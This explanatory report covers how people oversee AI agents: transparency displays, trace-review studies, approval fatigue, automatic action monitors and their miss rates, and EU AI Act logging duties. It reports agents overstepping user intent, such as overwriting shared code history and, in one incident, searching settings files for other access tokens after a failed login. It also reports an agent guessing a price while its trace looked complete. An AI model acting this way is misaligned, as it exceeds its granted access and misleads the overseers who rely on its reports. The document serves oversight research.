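None of these formats can make up for an inaccurate confidence score. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, 62% of the predictions about failed changes put the chance of success at 70% or higher. A display that showed "I'm not sure" only below 70% would have left that 62% without a warning.

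## Does seeing an agent's reasoning help people catch its mistakes?

Seeing an agent's reasoning has helped people catch its mistakes in some experiments but not in others. Supervisors of simulated uncrewed vehicles rejected more bad recommendations when the agent gave its reasons, although in one experiment adding one more detail undid most of the gain. People who checked a web agent's answers missed nearly half of the wrong ones, and a redesigned display made them more confident without helping them catch more. In a much larger experiment, people who read the full reasoning of one language model did worse on logic problems than people who saw only its answers.

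### Choosing between two plans

The older experiments tested displays for military operators based on the three-level model, which shows an agent's proposed action, then adds its reasons, then its predictions or doubts. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports a test of one such display for IMPACT, a project in which an agent helps one operator manage several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. The recommendation was sometimes wrong, so participants had to decide whether to follow it.

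Every participant used three versions of the display. The first showed only the plans. The second also showed how factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities had influenced the recommendation. The third added doubts, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

In the review for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara reports that participants accepted good recommendations about 76% of the time when they saw only the agent's plans, 87% when they also saw its reasons, and 89% when they saw its reasons and uncertainty. With the same three displays, they rejected bad recommendations about 55%, 67% and 81% of the time. The fuller displays did not slow their decisions or raise the workload they reported.

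The extra information helped participants tell good recommendations from bad. If it had only made them more suspicious, they would have rejected more of the good ones too. Suppose the recommended plan is right in 70 missions out of 100, and the alternative is right in the other 30. An operator who always accepts the recommendation will choose correctly 70 times. At the rates Mercado and colleagues measured, an operator who sees only the plans will also choose correctly about 70 times, so reviewing the plans doesn't improve the result. An operator who also sees the agent's reasons will choose correctly 81 times, and one who sees both its reasons and its doubts will do so about 87 times.

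These are the most encouraging results in this field, but they depended on the display always giving accurate information about the agent's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong. If the display showed that a vehicle was slow, it really was, and a participant could safely use that fact to overrule the agent. Operators of language-model agents can't count on the information they are shown being accurate.

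### One detail too many

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found that the same kind of addition could also do harm. In their first experiment, 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from a commander. Over three missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 changes of route, six of which were wrong. Each participant saw one of three kinds of message:

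- "Change to convoy path recommended"
- the same message with a reason, such as "Activity in area: Dense Fog"
- the same message with the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour.

The table shows the results alongside those of Mercado and colleagues. The convoy percentages come from the average number of errors in each group of 20 people.

| What the agent showed | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Good routes accepted | Bad routes rejected |
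|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | 76% | 55% | 93% | 46% |
| The recommendation and reasons | 87% | 67% | 91% | 81% |
| The same, plus doubts (plans) or the age of the report (routes) | 89% | 81% | 94% | 56% |

Seeing a short reason made a large difference to whether participants rejected bad routes. Eight participants accepted all six bad routes, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. Of the 17 who rejected every bad route, 15 had seen reasons in one form or the other.

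The reason probably helped because participants could see from it which fact to check. The commander sent everyone messages that either confirmed a hazard on the map or reported that it had cleared. These messages contained everything participants needed to choose the right route without RoboLeader. But someone who read "Dense Fog" knew to look for a message about fog, and could reject the detour if the fog had lifted.

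It is harder to explain why showing the report's age did so much harm. Wright and colleagues think it made the message ambiguous, and that participants who were unsure deferred to the agent. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. A participant who learns that a report of fog is an hour old still has to work out whether that counts for or against the detour. The message "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", by contrast, makes clear that the doubt is about speed. The three-level model's designers wanted operators to know when a plan relied on an old weather report, so a sensible designer could easily have added the report's age and expected it to help.

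Users' preferences would not have revealed the problem. Participants who saw only the reason made the fewest over-reliance errors, but they gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability. Trust was highest among those who also saw the age of the report, although only the difference in trust between these two groups was statistically significant.

Participants took about eight seconds to decide regardless of which message they saw, and their overall workload did not differ reliably. However, the simulation paused during each decision, so reading a longer message did not take their attention away from the cameras, as it might in the field.

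In a second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, and RoboLeader's messages explained how it had weighed each hazard. Seeing the reasons had little effect on how often people accepted bad suggestions. This fits the idea that reasons help mainly by pointing out information people would otherwise overlook, because here the map already showed the hazards on both routes. Individual differences, such as spatial ability, seemed to matter more than the display.

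### More information, mixed results

Bhaskara compared five studies of this kind, including the two above. Reasons generally improved performance, but the effect of anything beyond them was unpredictable.

In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched a robot accompany soldiers, and they answered questions about what it was doing. They understood its reasoning and its likely next state best when the display included predicted outcomes. When the display also showed the robot's uncertainty, their scores were no longer reliably better than with the simpler displays. In an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, people directed simulated soldiers and a robot along a route. They used the least fuel when they saw reasons for the suggested routes, and more fuel when the display also predicted how each choice would affect their supplies. Battery power did not show the same pattern.

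Stowers and colleagues gave participants a task much like the two-plan task. Their fullest display included the assumption quoted earlier, that a man would be found quickly. Participants accepted good recommendations most often with this display but rated it the least usable. Stowers and colleagues did not report enough statistics to show whether these differences were more than chance, so this is weak evidence for displaying assumptions.

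Papers about the interfaces are more positive. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which covers IMPACT and the soldiers' robot, reports that teams performed better as transparency increased. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) also reports benefits, though trust stopped rising once the interface showed uncertainty. Transparency can help on average while particular additions to an interface do harm.

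"More transparency" meant something different in each study. The highest level was a statement of doubt in one, a prediction in another and the age of a report in a third, so designers can't conclude from these studies whether operators should see two layers of information or three. Bhaskara also points out that only Selkowitz and colleagues measured whether participants understood the situation better, so it remains uncertain why showing reasons helped.

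### A guessed ticket price

Language-model agents give people a much longer record to check, and that record may not be accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft of whether people can find errors in an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

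The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser. Its trace contains a plan, a written description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, participants gave it three tasks at once and could edit its plan, take over the browser or try again. The table lists the completed attempts that still ended with a wrong result.

| Task | Wrong results | An error that someone missed |
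|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The trace listed three added items, but the cart contained two |
| Save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the examples in the appetiser section |
| Work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent could not find a child's ticket price and guessed it |

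The aquarium task shows how an agent can take sensible steps and still reach a wrong answer. To calculate the saving, it has to find the prices of a pass and a day ticket, multiply the day ticket price by four visits, and subtract the price of the pass. If it guesses a child's day ticket at $5 below the real price, the family's saving will be wrong by $20, even though every calculation is correct. The agent will still appear to have solved the problem because it followed every step, and the guess is only a small part of a long trace.

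In six attempts, the agent guessed the aquarium's price, and only three of the participants in those attempts noticed. None of the three then reached the right answer. Finding the error did not settle what the answer should be, because the aquarium charged different prices on different days and they wanted to handle this in different ways, such as taking the average or using only weekend prices.

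The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents could get a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not count this assumption as an error unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count of wrong results would have been higher.

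Some people saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the purpose, but trusted it anyway. Others looked closely only at the final result, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely, so they would not notice that a price was guessed if it was roughly right.

### Process or outcome?

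The second study compared three shorter displays of a finished run. Participants saw a question and the agent's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. The full trace was always available beside the shorter display.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes for wrong answers, 5.3 for correct ones |
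| Citations | A written justification with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 and 9.6 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist of what a correct answer needed, and a list of choices the agent had made | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 and 8.2 minutes |

The checklist describes the outcome rather than the process shown in the flowchart. For the aquarium, a flowchart might show the agent finding the pass price, finding the ticket prices and calculating the saving. It looks complete because the agent did take all of those steps. A checklist can include the requirement "uses the official price of a child's ticket", which the agent either met or did not.

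Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Others were reassured just by the presence of evidence, such as a screenshot for every criterion they could think of, and some didn't look at every screenshot. Involving users in planning may not solve this either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research by Gaole He and colleagues in which it did not lead to appropriate trust.

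People still cared about the process, and some used it to find errors. One participant realised that the agent had never read a review to check whether its writer had a child, although the question required this check. Several found the checklist hard to interpret because it separated the facts from the steps that had produced them. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. That extra checking may partly explain why they caught more errors with the checklist.

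The rates of 39%, 52% and 65% are tentative. The flowchart and checklist results differ by only six judgments. Each display had its own set of tasks, with only two wrong answers per set, so the errors shown with the checklist may have been easier to find. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. The results are a good reason to test checklists further, but they don't prove that checklists work better.

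The researchers also made all three displays by hand. Software that writes its own list of requirements and assumptions could leave out the important one, and the study can't show how often that would happen.

### The same number of errors, with more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. They had about five minutes per answer, and half the answers were wrong.

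The results use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the usual spread between observations:

g = (average with the new display − average with the standard display) ÷ standard deviation, with a correction for small samples

By convention, an effect size (g) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the standard one (g = −0.65). Their accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the standard one (g = 0.18). But when they missed an error, they were much more confident in their judgment with the new display (g = 0.85).

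On average, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the standard display and the same number with the new one, so the new display did not help them find more errors. The small improvement in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the standard display.

The figures for confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, are more worrying:

| What the participant did | Average confidence, standard display | Average confidence, new display |
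|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the standard display, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a correct one. An operator could treat that doubt as a reason to look again or ask a colleague. With the new display, this difference disappeared.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met it. A list like this makes the agent's claims about its work resemble the results of an independent inspection. One participant complained that the tick made the system look completely certain.

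Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check. Nine of the 12 participants verified calculations, and several compared screenshots with the text, but they missed errors elsewhere. Someone who confirms that the aquarium totals add up may feel more confident, but still doesn't know whether the guessed price is right.

The study had so few participants that even these effects are uncertain. The redesign could plausibly have saved a great deal of time or lost a little, and the increase in confidence could be as small as about zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life. The study is better evidence that a careful redesign did not solve the problem than of the exact size of any effect.

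### Reading a model's full reasoning

In a much larger experiment, *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues tested the reasoning text itself. They asked 559 people to solve ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. One group saw only a language model's answer, another read the model's full reasoning before seeing the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning next to the answer.

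The summary did not improve people's scores, but it made them trust the model more and enjoy using it more. People who read the full reasoning of an open-weight model that wrote at length solved fewer problems correctly than those who saw only the answer. In every group, participants greatly overestimated how well they had done.

The full reasoning and the summary differed in timing as well as length. Someone who reads several paragraphs of argument before seeing the answer may already be partly persuaded, whereas someone given a summary can look at the answer first. The experiment can't separate the effects of timing and length. Most operators of commercial agents see summaries, which the experiment suggests may raise their trust without changing their judgment.

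The overestimation seemed to come from how pleasant people found the interaction rather than how much they trusted the model. Fernandes and colleagues connect this to processing fluency, the tendency to feel that one has understood something because it is easy to read. This explanation has weaker support than the finding that nobody's self-assessment improved, because the researchers randomly assigned the displays but not how much people enjoyed them.

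The experiment is strong evidence that reasoning text doesn't automatically make people better judges of an answer, but it used logic problems, which differ from supervising an agent. The model took no actions, so participants had no action log to compare with its reasoning, and they were solving a problem rather than deciding whether to stop a run. The experiment therefore doesn't show that operators would do as well without a record of what an agent did.

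### Why a reason helped in one case and not in another

Reasons helped people in the convoy experiment but not in the LSAT logic test, even though both gave them everything they needed to check the answer. The likely reason is that checking took less effort in the convoy experiment. A participant who read "Dense Fog" only had to compare it with one of the commander's messages. Checking a page of logical argument means following each step and noticing what is missing, which may be as hard as solving the problem alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that when checking is cumbersome, people either do less of it or spend longer on it than the task itself would have taken.

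A reason is therefore most useful when it points to evidence that the agent did not write and that the operator can inspect quickly. In the invented rebooking example, the operator can check "B arrives at 17:40" against the airline's timetable in seconds. There is nothing to look up for "B offers the best balance of cost and convenience", and a longer explanation of that balance would add reading without making the claim easier to check.

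Links to evidence can also discourage a reader from looking beyond the agent's sources. One participant in the second Microsoft study said that citations made people think like the agent, even though the web contained many other sources. If the rebooking agent links to the three flights it found, the operator can confirm all three prices and still not learn about the overnight flight.

Some errors leave almost no evidence in the trace. When the agent failed to scroll down the recipe page, the trace showed only a screenshot with a heading and no record of the recipes it missed. In the third study, every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said he could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete. Rearranging how the agent's actions are displayed will not fix this, because the reader also needs a list of what the agent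 should have consulted.

Other errors are visible only to someone who knows what the operator wanted. The screenshots of the aquarium's website could show an unticked box for Washington residents, but that is an error only if the family lives there. A list of the agent's assumptions can include that the family lives outside Washington, which the family would recognise as false. Participants praised these lists, and in the second study two used them to find errors. In the third study, some participants disagreed with the agent's assumptions but had no way to change them and see a new answer. Several said the lists would be more useful in daily life than in an experiment using someone else's task, so the studies may have underestimated their value.

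In other respects, the experiments probably overstated how well people supervise agents at work. A third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, as were two-thirds of the answers in the second Microsoft study and half of those in the third. The Microsoft participants also had nothing to do but judge the answer. Wright and colleagues note that people tend to trust consistently reliable systems too much, particularly when they are busy. An operator whose agent has been right 50 times in a row will probably pay less attention to the next trace than these participants did, even if it contains the same guessed price.

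Fernandes and colleagues suggest that designers ask people for their own reasoning before showing them the model's. In the aquarium example, a parent could first write down which prices the calculation needs and where they should come from. If the child's ticket had no official price, the parent would see a gap in their own list instead of having to spot it among dozens of lines in the agent's reasoning. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise propose testing displays that make people think before they accept an answer. Neither team has yet tested this with people supervising an agent, and the extra thinking would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

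## What does transparency cost the operator?

Transparency mainly takes up the operator's attention, which is limited. An operator with ten busy agents would need a full working day just to skim every step the agents took. Approving steps one at a time doesn't solve this, because people soon approve nearly everything. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, professional testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Logs also cost money and can expose private data. An operator who has seen a trace may also get the blame for an error that nobody could have found in the time available.

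### A day of reading

Suppose an operator supervises ten agents that each take 200 steps a day, and reads each step for 15 seconds:

10 agents × 200 steps × 15 seconds = 30,000 seconds = 8 hours 20 minutes

Fifteen seconds is only enough time to skim a step, with none left to correct anything. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a user's prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, or roughly 240 words per action. At a normal reading pace of 240 words a minute, the output from 2,000 actions of that length would take more than 33 hours to read. Prompts in expert sessions typically produced 3,200 words each, compared with about 600 in novice sessions, so skilled users have the most to read.

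If software flags 5% of the steps and the operator reads only those, the reading takes 25 minutes. An operator can manage that every day, but safety then depends on what the software fails to flag.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an automatic check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar check at OpenAI missed about 10% of artificial cases of the same kind.

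Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 steps are harmful. With a 17% miss rate, three or four of them would be among the 1,900 steps that nobody reads. The operator could read a random 100 of those steps in another 25 minutes, but on a day with three missed harmful steps, the sample would have only about a 15% chance of including one. Over 20 such days, the chance rises to 96%. Sampling can therefore show the operator within a month that the flagging misses harmful steps, but it won't catch most of them in time.

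In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. These checks also screen mainly for destruction, leaks and weakened security, so they would probably not flag the rebooking agent's search for daytime flights.

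### Approval by habit

An approval prompt shows the operator one step and pauses the agent until the operator responds. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone isn't good evidence that users approve carelessly, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands that a perfect reviewer would approve too.

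The experiment is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 143 testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

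An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that the check had allowed, so adding a person to the check would have raised the total blocked to 943 and the success rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with the automatic check, which became the default on several of its paid plans that month. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer whose database was in danger might check more carefully. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't. Even so, 13.6% is so low that careful reading can't have been common.

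Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, since a plan contains more to disagree with. But reviewing a plan is a better use of limited attention than reviewing a fiftieth permission prompt, because the plan arrives before the work starts, when it is still easy to change.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Among users of the command-line version, 5% had rules that allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that in practice let the agent run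 almost anything, such as a rule allowing any Python command. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habit at OpenAI, where one settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex without the usual restrictions. Too many prompts can therefore leave an operator less protected than a few would.

### Interruptions and waiting

In a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative, since the ratio depends on the work and the settings. At that rate, the operator with ten agents would receive 144 requests in an eight-hour day, or one every 3 minutes 20 seconds.

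Handling a request takes longer than reading it, because the operator also has to leave other work, remember what the agent is doing, decide, and then return to that work. If all this takes two minutes per request, the day's requests take 4 hours 48 minutes. Agents are also idle while they wait for a response. If the operator takes five minutes to respond on average, an agent with 14 requests is idle for 70 minutes.

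OpenAI's remedy was a second agent that reviewed the 720 actions and left only three for the user. At that rate, the operator with ten agents would get less than one request a day. The operator would then rarely see what the agents were doing, and would have more to catch up on when a request did come.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually keeps three or four sessions running at once and checks in when he needs to. Usage data suggest that many people move towards this way of working. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or someone stops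 it.)

Anthropic reads the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but agents that run without approvals may just do more things that need stopping. Experienced users still did not interrupt 91% of turns, and nobody knows how many of those they should have interrupted.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of its stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. These questions require the operator's attention only when the agent detects that it is uncertain.

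### How experienced developers save effort

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report interviews with 17 developers who used software agents at least weekly. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight work:

- **Setting limits in advance**, for example with a list of things the agent must never delete.
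- **Planning with the agent**, which included breaking large tasks into small ones and sometimes writing the hardest piece of code themselves.
- **Watching the run** and stepping in when something went wrong.
- **Reviewing the result**, by reading the changes, running tests or asking another model to judge the work.

The developers rarely watched a run, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. In effect, they spent time before the run to save time during it. When an agent went off course, correcting it midway often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

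The developers talked most about reviewing the result, which was difficult partly because they had not written the code. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. They also felt they had to review everything again after each fix, since the agent might have changed something else along the way. To cope, they took four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as an account of what it did | Agents often depart from their plans |
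| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests may not cover the fault |
| Skimming the code, explanations and summaries for anything odd | A mistake may look ordinary |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest of these, because reading more doesn't help. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers. But agreement is weak evidence, because predictions can agree and still be wrong, as happened in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests.

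Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and they are probably right that people will always use some, because reading everything takes so long. The sample is no guide to how common each shortcut is. The interviews also date from July and August 2025 and mostly concern small tasks, so people who supervise agents for hours at a time may work differently.

### Storage, computing and private data

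Using the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. They give no figures for storage.

The storage a run needs depends largely on whether the software saves only the new text at each step or the whole prompt. Suppose each step adds 8 kilobytes of text to the agent's prompt. A 200-step run takes up 1.6 megabytes if the software saves only the new text, but about 160 megabytes if it saves the whole prompt, because it stores the earlier text again at every step. Neither amount matters to an operator with ten agents, but a bank with 10,000 such runs a day would store 16 gigabytes daily with the first method and 1.6 terabytes with the second.

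Checking the records automatically also takes computing power. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, one of Anthropic's systems for detecting policy violations originally added 23% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on the suspicious part. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies likewise vary monitoring by agent, watching one that checks loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings. People still have to judge the alerts. In computer security, staff face thousands of alerts a day, and 71% of those in monitoring centres report burnout.

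A more detailed log exposes more private information. The log of the invented rebooking would contain the traveller's name and movements, and perhaps a passport number. Anthropic recorded a real incident in which an agent failed to log in to a service and then searched settings files for other access tokens, which work like passwords. A complete log of such a search would include every token the agent found, so anyone allowed to read the log could use them. Software could replace each token with a label such as "token 3", which would still let a reviewer follow what the agent did with it. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common format for traces that includes rules on what to record, who may read it and how long to keep it.

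### What it costs to show too little

Hiding the details saves reading time but delays corrections. Suppose an agent makes a wrong assumption at step 10 of a 200-step run. An operator who notices at step 20 has to redo ten steps, while one who sees only the final result has to redo 190 and pay for that computation again. Developers complained about this when Claude Code stopped listing the files it read. Their concern fits Anthropic's data, in which the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Delay can also harm other people. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

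Operators also lose skill over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. When the agent does the work, the operator gets less practice and comes to understand the work less well. Routine approvals make the operator less attentive. The operator is then least prepared for the rare, difficult cases that still need a person. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

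Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could also affect the agents. If a developer counts approvals as successes and trains agents on them, a tired operator's approvals will lead the training to reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

Their evidence for the decline in people's abilities is indirect. It includes research on older automation, studies of people who rely too much on chatbots, developers' own accounts, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity. Few of these sources follow agent supervisors for months. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment fits their argument about attention, but the rate fell within single sessions, and rest might have reversed the drop.

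In Anthropic's usage data, 60% of novices' sessions that ran into trouble still achieved at least part of the goal, compared with 80–81% at every level from intermediate to expert. If the relationship is causal, this suggests that an expert who gets a little rusty loses less than a beginner who never learns the work because an agent always does it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, breaks, and moving people between tasks. They also recommend planting known errors in agents' work and tracking how long operators spend on each decision. They acknowledge that this would be workplace surveillance, so operators would give up some privacy for better oversight.

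They argue that better displays alone won't solve the problem, because operators need attention and judgement to use explanations, and long use of agents wears down both. But a display that shows the operator one important assumption takes much less of both to use than a full trace does.

### When is it quicker to do the work oneself?

Delegating a task takes more of the operator's time than doing it when:

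time to give instructions + (time per review × number of reviews) > time to do the task oneself

The number of reviews matters because the operator has to review each fix. If every attempt has the same chance p of being acceptable, the operator does 1/p reviews on average.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, the instructions take 10 minutes to write, and each review takes 20 minutes. If half the attempts are acceptable, the operator needs two reviews on average and spends 50 minutes, saving 10 minutes. If only a third are acceptable, the operator needs three reviews on average and spends 70 minutes. The operator breaks even when 40% of attempts are acceptable. Below a third, reviewing alone takes longer than doing the task by hand.

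The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often couldn't tell in advance how much guidance an agent would need, so they couldn't make this calculation before they started. Delegation is safest when a result is hard to produce but quick to check, such as a flight that meets five stated conditions. People who can't do a task at all may be unable to check the result, even though they seem to have the most to gain from delegating it. The developer who didn't know Go, for example, could not have reviewed the code reliably, however long it took.

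### Who gets the blame?

A further cost to operators is being blamed for failures they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person closest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. That person absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which early accounts blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed the command to close it, not its actual position.

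A trace can make an agent's operator look like the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps in a day and asks the operator to approve 144 of them, and one approved step deletes a customer's records. The log accurately records the approval, but an investigator who reads only that entry won't see that it was one of 144 requests that day. The investigator also won't know that about 19 out of 20 testers in an Anthropic experiment approved a dangerous command after 50 or more prompts. If nearly anyone would have made the same mistake, replacing the operator won't prevent the next one.

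Elish's idea fits some operators of agents better than others. The staff at Three Mile Island could not redesign their control room. A developer working on their own project can decide how many agents to run and which commands they can run without asking, and benefits from the extra speed. A developer who allowed every Python command bears some of the responsibility. An employee whose company assigns them ten agents and a daily target has much less choice. Mitchell and colleagues say that reviewers should not gain from approving an agent's work, and that employers should drop targets that discourage careful review.

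Responsibility for a missed error therefore depends less on whether the operator saw the step than on whether a competent person could have found the error from that display, in the time allowed, and still stopped the action. Employers can test this beforehand by planting known errors. If their reviewers catch only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, an approval is poor evidence that anyone checked the step and a poor reason to blame the person who approved it.

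## What must operators be shown by law?

For uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the system must be able to keep a log, and the people overseeing it must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it. These duties start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and most coding and travel agents fall outside them. The Act does not require anyone to show operators an agent's chain of thought. People affected by a decision have separate rights to an explanation, and one of these comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation than anything the Act gives operators.

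### Who has duties, and from when

The Act divides most responsibilities between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The person who supervises an agent is usually an employee of the deployer. Confusingly, the Act uses "operator" for the companies, not the supervisor. Someone who uses an agent privately, for example to book a holiday, is not a deployer.

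A system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product (Annex I) or because of its use (Annex III). The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy. Rebooking a business trip is not on the list. A company that gives its staff a rebooking agent still has to support their "AI literacy", but it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level.

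The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, reproduces the amendments in full). A system on the market by its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies often replace the language model behind an agent, and they could dispute whether that is a significant design change.

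### Logs, instructions and a stop button

Under Article 12, providers must build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's annotated text of *Article 12*, the log must cover events that help people identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. A log of tool calls and results would probably meet most of this requirement. The article does not mention reasoning, and a chain of thought could not replace the log because it is only the model's account of its work.

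*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading, in which a log should show how the reviewer exercised oversight as well as the inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. It reasons that when people and AI work together, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. But Article 12 explicitly requires a record of who verified a result only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. That makes it harder to argue that every other deployer has the same duty, though a careful one would keep such a record anyway.

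The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and logs. The provider has to describe any features that help explain an output only "where applicable". Most of the required information is about the system in general, so a provider could comply without giving a reason for each decision.

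The law doesn't require a confidence score either. But if the system shows one, the provider would have trouble arguing that the output is sufficiently transparent unless the instructions explain what the score refers to and how well calibrated it is.

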